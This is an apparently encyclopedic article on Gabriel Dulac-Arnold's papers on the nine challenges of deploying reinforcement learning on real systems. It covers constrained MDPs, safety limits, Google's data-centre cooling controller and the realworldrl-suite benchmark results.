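# Gabriel Dulac-Arnold on the obstacles to deploying reinforcement learning safely

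## The author, the two papers and the nine challenges

Gabriel Dulac-Arnold is a research scientist at Google who works on reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a program to choose actions by rewarding it for their results. By the late 2010s RL programs had reached superhuman performance at Go and many video games, but companies had been much slower to use RL to run real machinery and services. Dulac-Arnold is the first author of two papers that try to explain why. He and his co-authors name nine challenges that make RL harder to use on a working system than in research.

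### How reinforcement learning works

An RL controller might run the pump that cools a server room. Every hour it reads the temperature and sets the pump to slow or fast. The readings make up the state, and the pump setting is the action. The reward is a number that scores each hour, such as −1 for the electricity used at the slow setting or −3 at the fast setting, with a further −10 if the room overheats. The policy is the rule the controller uses to pick an action from what it observes, such as "fast above 26 degrees, otherwise slow". The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one day. An RL algorithm starts with a poor policy, tries actions, and shifts the policy toward the actions that led to higher return. It has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

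The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how much the future counts. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

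Suppose that running the pump slow on a hot afternoon lets the room overheat an hour later. Choosing slow twice gives rewards of −1 and then −11, while fast followed by slow gives −3 and then −1. With γ = 0.9 the first plan is worth −10.9 and the second −3.9, so the controller learns to run the pump fast. With γ below 0.2 it would choose slow, because the next hour would hardly count.

An MDP also assumes that the current state contains everything that helps predict the next one. If scale is building up inside the pump and no sensor detects it, the controller's readings do not meet that condition.

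### The author and the publication history

According to his undated Google Research staff biography, Gabriel Dulac-Arnold joined Google as a research scientist at DeepMind, its AI laboratory, where he worked on using RL to cut the energy use of Google's data centres. He then moved to Google Brain, another research group, to study more generally what keeps machine learning out of real systems. His papers list his affiliation as Google Brain in Paris in 2019 and Google Research in Paris from 2020. The contributor list in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a family of large language models that reason before they answer, includes his name but does not show his team.

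His interest in practical obstacles predates the two papers. His dblp bibliography, *Gabriel Dulac-Arnold*, begins in 2011 with text classification, and by 2012 it includes work on RL with very large sets of actions, which he returned to in 2015. In 2017 he co-wrote a paper on using demonstrations to speed up RL for real-world use. Later entries cover offline RL, in which a program learns from logged data alone, and robotics, including an agility benchmark for four-legged robots.

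*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019), the first of the two papers, sets out the nine challenges. It appeared as a preprint in April 2019. Daniel Mankowitz and Todd Hester both worked at DeepMind, in London and Seattle. The paper's footer refers to the main proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, but Google Research lists it as a workshop paper at that conference.

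Seven people wrote the second paper, which exists in two versions. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) released it as a preprint in March 2020, titled *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. The journal *Machine Learning* published a revised version in April 2021, titled *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2021). Both versions mark Dulac-Arnold, Nir Levine and Mankowitz as equal contributors, although the work is often credited to Dulac-Arnold alone. The other authors are Jerry Li, Cosmin Paduraru, Sven Gowal and Hester.

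### The argument

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues begin with the conditions under which RL had succeeded. In a simulator, data is effectively unlimited and bad actions do no harm, so a program can crash a simulated car a million times while learning to drive. The simulated world also follows clean rules, often with no randomness.

Real systems rarely come with a simulator that good. Some are too complicated to model properly, such as data-centre cooling plants or tasks that involve deformable objects. Others vary too much. For example, a robot arm that assembles arbitrary objects would need a new model for each one. Without a simulator, the program must learn from the real system's data and explore on that system too.

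Training on a real system makes data scarce. The system runs at its own pace, and often only one copy exists, so researchers can't collect experience from hundreds or thousands of copies at once, as they commonly do in research. Slow systems may allow only one decision an hour, or one every few months. Mistakes during training can also do real harm. RL researchers often let a program behave wildly in training and evaluate it afterwards in a separate test, but a real system has no separate training environment, so the program has to perform reasonably well and act safely while it is still learning.

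The researchers then turn to evaluation. Many RL papers report the average return per episode, which makes sense if return is all that anyone cares about, but operators usually care about more. Two cooling controllers could have the same average return even though one runs steadily and the other saves electricity on most days but overheats the room on one day in fifty. The operator would refuse the second controller, yet the average doesn't distinguish it from the first. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore want evaluations to cover the worst-served user or the hardest object as well as the typical one. They also want a separate count of safety violations, since respecting safety can matter much more than maximising return.

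The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence that it explains the slow uptake of RL is informal. Dulac-Arnold and his colleagues give examples from many industries but no survey of failed deployments. In 2019 they attributed the slow uptake "in large part" to the gap between research set-ups and real systems, and a year later they strengthened this to "primarily". Cost, a lack of trained staff or existing controllers that already worked well enough could also have kept RL out, but the researchers do not weigh these against the technical obstacles.

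The uptake of RL is no longer slow, now that developers use it to train the leading language models. Google used it to teach the Gemini 2.5 models to spend more computation on a question before answering, and reported in 2025 that its latest models served more than 1.5 billion people a month through the AI summaries in its search engine. This success can be reconciled with the 2019 argument. A language model that gets a practice problem wrong harms nobody, and its developer can run many attempts in parallel. Google's engineers also concentrated on "verifiable rewards", which a program can check automatically. A simulator provides much the same favourable conditions, but a cooling plant still lacks most of them.

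### The nine challenges

The order of the challenges changed between the papers. The table uses the numbers from the second paper, in which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues illustrate the challenges with three applications: a robot that handles objects, a program that learns from health records and helps doctors choose treatments, and a system that recommends items to users. A dash means they gave no example.

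| Challenge | Robot | Healthcare | Recommender system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning from limited samples | Robot time is expensive | Records may be scarce | – |
| 2. Delays in sensors, actuators or rewards | Motors and sensors lag | Treatments take hours to months to show effects | Users respond late |
| 3. Very many possible states and actions | – | – | Millions or even billions of items to choose from |
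| 4. Constraints that the system should never or rarely break | Limits on joint speed and acceleration | Dosage limits and allergies | – |
| 5. Partial observability: the agent sees only part of what determines the next state | Objects react in unexpected ways | Patients react unpredictably | Nobody knows what the user is thinking |
| 6. Several goals, or poorly specified ones | Speed, energy use and wear | Attacking the disease while sparing the patient | Engagement, revenue, cost, diversity and fairness |
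| 7. Fast decisions | Smooth and safe movement needs quick responses | – | Answers within milliseconds |
| 8. Learning offline from logs | Records of remote operation or of simpler controllers | Existing health records | Logs of past interactions |
| 9. Policies that people can understand | – | Doctors need to know the policy's long-term aims | Recommendations shape the user's experience |

In the third challenge, the number of actions matters less than how the actions relate to each other. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that millions of related actions are easier to learn than a couple of hundred unrelated ones, since a program that cannot generalise from one action to another has to try each one often enough to learn about it. Dulac-Arnold's 2015 method uses these relations. The program first produces a rough candidate action as a list of numbers, then looks for the closest action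 that exists.

The sixth challenge has as much to do with people as with algorithms. Owners of a system often lack a clear picture of what they want. They train an agent to improve one measure and then discover others that they also needed to protect. In practice the reward is often a weighted sum of several smaller rewards,

r(s, a) = α₁r₁(s, a) + … + α_K r_K(s, a),

where one term might score speed and another energy use. The 2019 proposal is to report the total for each term separately, so that the owners can see which compromise the policy has made and decide whether they like it. The same challenge covers unevenness across cases, since a factory needs a controller that works on every robot. For this the researchers suggest a measure called conditional value at risk, which judges a policy by the bad end of its range of outcomes and not by the average.

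The seventh challenge is real-time operation. Engineers cannot speed up a physical system to collect more data or pause it while the algorithm plans. The algorithm may have milliseconds to respond on a robot, or minutes in a building's control system. The delays in the second challenge vary even more, from the lag in a robot vehicle's brakes to the weeks it can take for a user's behaviour to show whether a recommendation was good.

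In 2020 the researchers described the challenges as "independent", but some of them overlap. For example, giving the learning program a record of recent events can help with both delays and partial observability. In earlier work Hester and a colleague, Stone, gave the program a robot vehicle's recent history so that it could learn how late the brakes would act. DeepMind's Atari-playing program received four successive frames of the game at once, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, for example. Hester and Stone had also published a list of four challenges for robots: limited samples, large state and action spaces, delays and real-time decisions. The nine challenges include all four, along with additions such as safety constraints and learning from logs.

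### From definitions to experiments

In the 2019 paper, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues explain each challenge, review earlier approaches to it and suggest a way to measure progress. They also propose a way to build all nine into one test, starting from a simulated humanoid body that has to learn to move. For instance, the experimenter would draw new values for friction and mass in every evaluation episode, and hold the program's commands in a queue to imitate slow motors.

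For the second paper, the researchers built simulated tasks for eight of the nine challenges, trained two leading RL algorithms on them, and released the code as the realworldrl-suite. They left out explainability, and the 2019 paper suggests a likely reason: no change to a simulator can create that challenge, and measuring it requires human judges to report how well they understand a policy's intent.

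The measures changed as well. In 2019 the measure for limited samples was the smallest amount of data from which an algorithm could learn a policy whose return exceeds a chosen threshold. For the experiments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues replaced it with a form of regret, which adds up how far the agent falls short while it learns:

regret = (K·R* − sum of the returns in the episodes before K) / R*

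Here R* is the best average return that any of the tested algorithms reached by the end of training, and K is the episode at which the agent settles near that level. If R* is 100 and an agent earns 0, 20, 60 and 80 in four episodes before it settles, the shortfall is 240, or 2.4 episodes' worth of the best performance. The new measure suits the argument better than the old one because every bad episode during learning has consequences on a real system, and a count of data alone does not measure how bad those episodes were.

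### What "safety" means in these papers

Safety here means keeping a controlled system within stated limits. Some limits protect the system itself, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum battery level. Others protect its surroundings, such as a cap on the speed of a robot's hand or a requirement to avoid moving obstacles. For the simulated humanoid, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose limits on joint angles and on the force with which the feet strike the ground. They also propose encouraging the body to land on its pelvis when it falls. The limits apply both during learning and afterwards.

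Neither paper addresses whether a very capable AI system might pursue goals that its makers never intended. They come closest under the sixth challenge, where the 2019 paper cites work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on inferring the reward a designer intended from the one the designer wrote down. Dulac-Arnold does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI risk in this wider sense. His 2020 talk, which Stojic (2020) announced for the company Secondmind in *Seminar*, kept to the nine challenges and offline RL.

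## Safety constraints

Software needs safety limits just as machinery does, because a bad controller can crash it or show users improper content. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that an RL program should account for these limits explicitly, rather than only as another term in its reward.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a list of costs to the MDP and gives each cost a limit. The learning problem becomes

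maximise R(π) over π ∈ Π, subject to C^k(π) ≤ V_k for k = 1, …, K.

Here Π is the set of available policies, R(π) is the return of policy π, and K is the number of constraints. For constraint k, c_k(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s. C^k(π) combines those costs over time, and can be a total up to the end of the task, a discounted total or an average. V_k is the highest C^k(π) that the operator will accept.

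In the server room, the cost might be 1 for each hour above 30 degrees, with a limit of 0.5 a day. Researchers usually apply the limit to the expected cost, so a controller that overheats the room for five hours on one day in ten meets it, with an average cost of 0.5 a day. A limit of zero would rule out that controller, but there may be no policy that can meet it.

Operators often don't know the right limit in advance. For these cases, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point to the budgeted MDP, which leaves the limit, V_k, open. The program learns how to act under each possible limit, and the operator then compares the results and picks a limit. This suits systems where a small violation is tolerable if it brings a large gain.

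The count of safety violations that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues want alongside the return has one entry for each constraint:

J^safety(π) = (Σᵢ c₁(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, Σᵢ c_K(sᵢ, aᵢ))

Earlier researchers had added all violations into a single total. The total is a useful summary, but it could hide a rise in pump overloads if minor temperature breaches fell. Dulac-Arnold and his colleagues recommend tracking the count for each type of violation during training and in operation.

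Some methods keep the program within safety limits while it learns. Hester and Paduraru, two of Dulac-Arnold's co-authors, had helped develop one that adds a safety layer to the policy's neural network. The layer corrects any action that would probably break a limit, and a program using it learned its task without any violations. Other methods break limits during training but produce a finished policy that respects them, so they are better suited to training in a simulator than on a real system.

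Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also report two practical problems. Violations are rare in a system's logs, presumably because the existing controller avoids them, so the logs contain little evidence of which conditions are unsafe. Operators and product managers also take many constraints for granted and never state them. Someone who runs a pump by hand may know not to switch it on and off every minute, but a CMDP enforces only the constraints specified in it. The researchers recommend working closely with the people who know the system.

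### Watchdogs and Google's cooling controller

Engineers often pair a learned policy with a watchdog, a fallback system that takes over when the policy breaks a safety limit. In 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote that designers should not rely on the watchdog. They explained a year later that a policy trained without regard to the limits may settle on a poor solution that depends on the watchdog for safety.

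Suppose a watchdog runs the server-room pump at full speed whenever the temperature passes 30 degrees, and the policy's reward penalizes only the electricity used at the policy's own settings. The policy gets the highest return by running the pump slowly until the watchdog takes over. The room is then at its temperature limit every hot afternoon, and a single fault in the watchdog would let it overheat.

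The researchers did not test this argument, and a later experiment shows that a policy can sometimes rely on a safeguard successfully. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that learn how long to wait between measurements. In one version, an override takes control whenever a check predicts danger at the next step. In another, the controller receives a penalty for danger, with a weight that adjusts during training. The override version had no violations, by construction, while the penalty version had a violation rate of up to 35% on a simulated quadrotor and had to measure more often. However, the override needs a reliable prediction of the next step, which might not be possible for a pump with hidden scale inside it.

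Google's cooling controller combined a policy that accounts for safety limits with several backups. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, describe how the system took direct control of cooling in several data centres, where operators had previously carried out its recommendations by hand. Every five minutes the system reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use. The system then looks for the actions that use the least energy while meeting safety constraints.

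Several safeguards surround that choice:

- The system discards any action that it has low confidence in.
- It checks the chosen actions against a list of constraints that the operators wrote.
- The local control system in the data centre checks the instructions again, against its own constraints.
- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the older on-site rules take over.

Google also kept the controller within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some energy savings for safety. Even so, Gasparik and colleagues report that savings relative to the period before AI control grew from 12% at launch to around 30% over nine months.

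This design fits the advice in the two papers because the constraints shape the choice of action before any backup intervenes. But Google gave no figures on how often the local system rejected an instruction or operators took over, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the safety came from the backups.

### The constraint experiment

In their own experiments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added yes-or-no constraints to four simulated tasks. In the simplest, cart-pole, a cart must swing a hinged pole upright and balance it by moving along a track. The other three tasks involve a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, with limits on quantities such as joint angles, joint speeds and the force of a footstep or fall.

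Cart-pole has three constraints, where x is the cart's position and θ is the pole's angle from upright:

- **Position:** the cart must stay within a section of the track, x_l < x < x_r.
- **Acceleration:** the cart's acceleration must stay below a maximum, ẍ < A_max.
- **Pole speed near balance:** either |θ| > θ_L or θ̇ < θ̇_V. The pole may swing fast while it is far from upright, but must move slowly once it is close.

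A setting called safety_coeff controls how hard the limits are to satisfy, from 0 (hardest) to 1 (easiest). The researchers trained policies on each task and counted the violations once learning had levelled off. Violations rose as the setting approached 0.

This rise shows little about how hard it is to learn under constraints, because the learning program ignored them. More of the same movements counted as violations when the limits were stricter.

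Even at the loosest setting, the violations clustered in certain phases of an episode. On cart-pole, the program broke the limits more often while the cart was swinging back and forth to raise the pole. A count for the whole episode would not show an engineer which phase needs protection.

### Mixing safety into the reward

In another experiment the researchers did give the program a reason to respect the limits. They replaced the task's reward with a mixture,

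r_m = (1 − α)r_b + αr_c,

where r_b is the original reward, r_c is the number of constraints satisfied at that moment, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. They held safety_coeff at 0.5, varied α, and trained the paper's two RL algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. As α rose, the policies soon began to respect the constraints. When it rose too far, performance on the original task fell quickly.

An invented example shows how the mixture works. Policy A earns a base reward of 0.8 per step and satisfies one constraint out of three. Policy B earns 0.3 and satisfies all three. Their mixed rewards are

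A: 0.8(1 − α) + α = 0.8 + 0.2α
B: 0.3(1 − α) + 3α = 0.3 + 2.7α

Policies A and B are equal at α = 0.2. Below that the program selects A, which breaks two limits at every step, and above it the program selects B. The switching point depends on the units of the reward. Doubling the scale of r_b would move it to α = 1/3 without changing either policy.

Under a CMDP that requires all three constraints to hold, A would be unacceptable however much reward it earned. The operator sets the acceptable level of violation directly instead of guessing which α will produce it.

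Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same case for deep learning in general. They cite a task that required removing at least half of a neural network's connections. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method could meet the requirement in one. They also argue that penalties make accountability harder, because lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning, while relaxing a stated limit visibly changes the requirement. They accept that penalties may suit softer preferences, such as using less energy where possible.

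Ramirez and colleagues also prove that for some problems no fixed weight leads to the right answer. For an invented illustration, take a cost limit of 5 and three policies:

| Policy | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate | 4 | 5 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |

Of the three policies, the moderate one has the highest return within the limit. But a program that maximises return minus w times cost never chooses it. The program chooses the reckless policy when w is below 1 and the idle policy when w is above 1. It can partly get around this by tossing a coin at the start of each episode to decide which of those two policies to follow. Its average return and average cost are then both 5, which satisfies the CMDP's constraint. Half of the episodes still have a cost of 10, so an operator who wants the limit to hold in every episode needs a stricter constraint.

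### Testing the claim on the suite

Neither experiment used an algorithm designed for constraints. One program did not take the limits into account, and the limits affected the others only through the mixture. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues base their conclusion that explicit constraints are preferable on argument rather than a measured comparison. The suite's combined benchmark also omits constraints.

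Later in 2020, *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues) compared several ways of handling constraints on the same four tasks. Mankowitz and Levine had also worked on the suite.

Their constrained algorithm uses a common technique, the Lagrangian method. It turns the CMDP into a reward with a penalty whose weight λ changes during training. With a single constraint, the program looks for a policy that maximises

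R(π) − λ(C(π) − V),

and after each round it updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − V)).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint. λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls once the cost is below it. The step size η sets how fast λ changes.

Calian and colleagues compared this learned price with four fixed ones, and with a method of their own called MetaL, which also learns the step size. They scored each method by its return minus 1,000 times the overshoot, which is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The results are averages over all tasks and limits:

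| Method | Return | Overshoot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| Fixed price 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed price 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| Fixed price 10 | 385 | 0.18 | 209 |
| Fixed price 100 | 315 | 0.20 | 119 |
| Learned price | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| Learned price and step size (MetaL) | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |

The plain constrained method did worse than the best fixed penalty weight, and about as well as a fixed weight of 1. These averages are weak evidence against the claim because they include many tasks whose limits no policy could meet while doing the task. On those tasks the constraint violation never falls below the limit, so the penalty weight keeps rising until the policy earns little reward. MetaL avoids this because its step size shrinks and the penalty weight settles.

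With the loosest limits in the study, which a policy could meet, the plain constrained method performed about as well as MetaL. A penalty weight of 0.1 was the best fixed weight overall, but it failed completely on the humanoid.

The comparison also depends on the scoring weight for overshoot, which is itself a fixed penalty. The researchers set it at 1,000 so that safety and performance would count about equally. If it were above roughly 2,600, the learned penalty would score better than the fixed penalty of 0.1. The case for explicit constraints is therefore strongest when the limits are achievable and firm. According to the two original papers, operators often have trouble stating such limits.

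The other follow-up, *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020), tested whether a policy still meets its constraints when the system changes. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues trained policies that met their constraints, then altered the simulated bodies, for example by lengthening the cart's pole. As the changes grew, returns fell and constraint violations increased.

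They then trained policies against the worst of several versions of each body. On versions not used in training, this cut the average overshoot from 0.18 to 0.10 for D4PG and from 0.19 to 0.10 for DMPO, and returns rose too. In one walking task, though, the robust policies stayed so far below the limit that they may have been too cautious. The method also requires knowing how each altered body would respond to every action. A simulator can provide this, but the original papers address systems that often lack a good one.

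### Constrained RL in 2025 and 2026

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is still the usual starting point for safe reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish et al., 2025) bases its overview of the field on CMDPs.

A larger comparison, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), supports explicit constraints more clearly. It tested seven safety methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. Most of the methods build on PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode stayed below a set limit. PPO with the costs subtracted from its reward was safe in 50% of cases, while PPO that learned how heavily to penalize costs was safe in 96%. Both were safe in 88% of cases at the easiest level, but at the hardest, the subtraction method fell to 25% and the learned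 penalty reached 100%.

However, the method with a learned penalty performed best among the safe methods in only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. A method called P3O, which raises its penalty when the program breaks the limit, came first in 8, but it was safe in only 71% of cases. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case. Learning from camera images was even harder, and on five of the eight tasks no method they tried learned a useful policy that way, even when it could ignore safety.

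Findings differ on how sensitive these methods are to tuning. Ramirez and colleagues found that a learned penalty weight hit its constraint target across a wide range of step sizes, but they tested it on classification, not RL. In one set of RL tests in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), the return fell from 0.607 to zero as the step size rose from 0.01 to 0.15. Tomilin and colleagues found that safety costs stayed near the limit under most settings, while the reward varied much more. A badly tuned penalty weight may therefore harm performance more than safety.

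Safety during training remains a weak point. The penalty weight on constraint violations can rise too high and then fall too far, because the policy takes time to respond to it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares three rules for updating this weight. On a simulated car task, the standard rule had a violation rate of 90% during training. A rule that also factors in how fast the constraint cost is changing had a violation rate of 85%. The paper's new rule reduced it to 50%, which would still be far too high for training on a real car.

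## Partial observability, changing systems and the combined benchmark

A policy can stay within every limit during training and still break one later because something it cannot observe has changed. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues treat hidden information and changing systems as a single challenge, the fifth of their nine. They tested it on its own and then together with most of the others.

### Hidden state

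Operators rarely measure the wear on a motor, the build-up in a pipe or the mood of someone reading a list of recommendations, yet all of these affect what happens next. This hidden state can look like noise, drift or randomness in the data. A worn sensor produces noisy readings. As a pump loses efficiency, the system drifts, and the same setting cools the room a little less each month. When a program controls slightly different robots in the same way, their behavior can seem random.

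The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives an observation x instead of the state s. An observation function, O(x | s), gives the probability of each observation in each state.

In the server room, the temperature reading is the observation, while the state also includes any scale inside the pump. Suppose one pump in five has scale. On hot afternoons at the slow setting, the temperature rises in 90% of hours with a scaled pump and in 30% of hours with a clean one. If the hours are independent given the pump's condition, one rise raises the probability of scale from 20% to 43%, and three in a row raise it to 87%. A policy that uses only the latest reading cannot combine evidence from several hours.

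Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of statistical methods, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, that an agent can always restore the MDP's assumption by treating its whole history as the state. The history soon becomes too large to learn from, so practical methods keep only part of it or compress it.

### Four remedies and the robust MDP

The simplest remedy for partial observability is to give the agent its last few observations, as DeepMind did with four frames of an Atari game. This works only if those observations contain the information the agent is missing. Four hourly temperatures, for example, would reveal little about scale that builds up over a year.

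A recurrent neural network keeps a summary of the past and updates it with each observation. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, in which a recurrent version of the Atari program received one frame at a time and played as well as the version that received four.

Engineers can also prepare a policy for variation before deploying it on the real system. In domain randomization, they train it on many versions of a simulation and average the learning errors across them. In system identification, they train it to infer the characteristics of the system it is running on and adjust to them.

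The robust MDP is a more cautious approach. It replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a collection of candidates, P, called the uncertainty set. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

J(π) = inf over p ∈ P of E_p[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where "inf" means the lowest value across the candidates. The policy therefore has to do well under the worst of them.

The server room shows how these approaches can disagree. With the electricity costs used earlier, a day at the slow setting costs 24 and a day at the fast setting costs 72. Suppose that a scaled pump on slow lets the room overheat for six hours, at a further cost of 10 an hour:

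| Policy | Clean pump | Scaled pump | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | −24 | −84 | −54 |
| Always fast | −72 | −72 | −72 |
| Identify the pump, then choose | −24 | −72 | −48 |

If the pump must always run slow or always run fast, a robust controller chooses fast, because its worst result is then −72 instead of −84. Domain randomization with equal numbers of clean and scaled pumps leads to the slow setting, which has the better average. Identifying whether the pump is clean or scaled gives a better result than either setting, but that advantage is reduced by whatever the controller loses while it finds out.

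Robust policies tend to be overly conservative, and researchers have developed less conservative "soft-robust" versions. Domain randomization and robust training are also limited because both depend on the designer to think of the right variations in advance.

### The realworldrl-suite

The suite adds difficulties to the DeepMind Control Suite, an existing set of simulated control tasks. It covers eight tasks: swinging up or balancing a pole on a cart, making a two-legged walker or a four-legged robot walk or run, and making a humanoid stand or walk. Extra code between the agent and the simulator alters what passes between them, for example by delaying an action or replacing a sensor reading with zero. The experimenter sets the strength of each difficulty and can switch on several at once.

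In *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*, Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020) say they wanted to let researchers test ideas without slow, expensive experiments on real systems. They accepted that moving from simulation to a real system would bring further problems.

The team ran its experiments on four of the tasks: the cart-pole swing-up, and walking with each of the three bodies. They trained D4PG and DMPO for 30,000 episodes per run and repeated each run with five random seeds, since chance affects how well an RL program learns. They usually scored a run by its mean return over the last 100 training episodes, with no separate test phase.

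The researchers chose two strong but dissimilar algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. D4PG learns a policy that gives one action for each observation, and it adds noise to that action to explore, while DMPO learns a probability distribution over actions. The team left out other popular algorithms, such as PPO, because they judged that the extra insight would not justify the environmental impact of thousands more runs.

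### Faulty sensors and changing bodies

In the sensor experiments, each sensor had a fixed chance of failing at every step, from 0 to 70%, and a failure lasted up to 50 steps. A stuck sensor repeated its last value, and a dropped sensor sent zero. Both faults substantially reduced the agents' final performance. At low failure levels, stuck sensors did less harm than dropped ones, even though the agent loses the same information either way. This is probably because the last reading stays close to the true value for a few steps, while zero may be far from it.

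The team also added random noise to the readings and, in another test, up to 100 extra meaningless readings. The meaningless readings barely affected final returns on three of the four tasks, though they sometimes slowed learning. An agent can learn to ignore a reading that is always useless, but a sensor that is usually right is harder to deal with because the agent has to detect when it fails.

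An agent often needs memory to notice a failure, and neither agent appears to have had any. The researchers list ordinary feedforward networks for both and do not report trying stacked observations or recurrent networks. Their results show how much these faults harm standard agents, but not how much of that harm the known remedies would undo.

To test changing systems, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues took D4PG policies that had learned their tasks on unmodified bodies and changed one physical property at a time, such as the length of the pole or the friction of the ground. In many cases the policy failed completely, though the effect depended heavily on which property had changed.

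They then varied the bodies during training, with a new value for each episode. In the uniform version, the program drew the value at random from a range. In the cyclic version, the value rose in random steps until it reached the top of the range, then jumped back to the bottom. This imitates equipment that wears out until someone repairs it. For the pole, whose normal length is 1.0, the narrowest range was 0.9 to 1.1 and the widest 0.3 to 3.0. Wider ranges slowed learning on all four tasks.

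With cyclic wear, steps of the typical size take the pole's length through its whole range in roughly 10 to 15 episodes, so an agent would go through about 2,000 rounds of wear and repair in 30,000 episodes. A real pump might take years to complete one round. The experiment is therefore closer to domain randomization than to the problem an operator faces, which is a slow decline that the controller has never encountered.

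### The combined benchmark

Real systems often have many of these difficulties at once, so the researchers combined them at three levels:

| Difficulty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action delay | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
| Observation delay | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
| Reward delay | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| Time each action lasts | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
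| Noise on actions and observations (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Chance that a sensor sticks | 0.01, for 1 step | 0.05, for 5 steps | 0.1, for 10 steps |
| Chance that a sensor drops out | 0.01, for 1 step | 0.05, for 5 steps | 0.1, for 10 steps |
| Meaningless extra readings | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Pole length (normally 1.0) | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 |

The walker's thighs, the four-legged robot's shins and the damping in the humanoid's joints vary in place of the pole.

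The Easy settings look mild. An action that lasts one step is normal, so that row adds no difficulty at all. For the others, the researchers picked levels at which the agents had still come close to their best performance when they faced each difficulty alone. Even so, D4PG's average returns fell sharply:

| Task | No added difficulty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
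| Walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

DMPO did slightly worse on most settings, and on the humanoid its return fell from 788 to 1.3 at the Easy level. The four-legged robot did best, probably because it is the most stable of the bodies. Its higher score on Hard than on Medium means little, since the standard deviations at both levels are above 120.

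These results support the claim that difficulties a standard agent can handle separately can defeat it when combined. The settings partly explain why. On Easy, the agent sees the body as it was three steps ago, and its actions take effect three steps later. Each action therefore responds to a state that is six steps old, and an unstable body may have fallen by then.

The levels are also unevenly spaced. If a working sensor fails with the listed probability at each step, it drops out about 1% of the time on Easy, 20% on Medium and half of the time on Hard. Sensors get stuck for a similar share of the time. On Hard, fewer than a quarter of the readings are neither dropped nor stuck, and those arrive nine steps late and very noisy. The researchers give no score for a controller designed for such conditions, so the table doesn't show how much better an agent could do.

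### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark omits safety constraints and mixed rewards, so an agent could score highly while breaking every limit described in the previous section.

The cause of the fall in returns is also unclear. The researchers did not repeat the test with one difficulty removed at a time, which would have shown whether delays, noise or sensor faults lowered returns the most. Training also stopped after 30,000 episodes, when an agent that learns slowly may have the same score as one that can never learn the task. DMPO's lower return on the unmodified humanoid suggests that it was learning slowly even without the added difficulties.

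The humanoid's damping settings are also odd. The journal version gives the default joint damping as 0.1, but the Easy level draws values between 0.6 and 0.8, six to eight times the default. Medium (0.5 to 0.9) and Hard (0.4 to 1.0) exclude the default too, whereas the other three bodies vary around their default or upward from it. The same numbers appear in two tables without an explanation, and the default may be a misprint. If it is correct, the higher damping partly explains the humanoid's collapse, but probably not all of it, because the researchers chose Easy levels that the agents could handle one at a time.

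The researchers call both agents naive learners. They had tuned the agents on the unmodified tasks and intended the scores as a baseline for others to beat.

### Later scores and upkeep

Few researchers seem to have taken up that invitation. Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, ran the three levels on the walker and the four-legged robot. Their agent first explored an unmodified simulation without rewards and learned to predict how the body moves. It then practiced on the modified task for 100,000 frames. It did better on the four-legged robot's Easy and Medium levels than a similar agent trained from scratch on a million frames.

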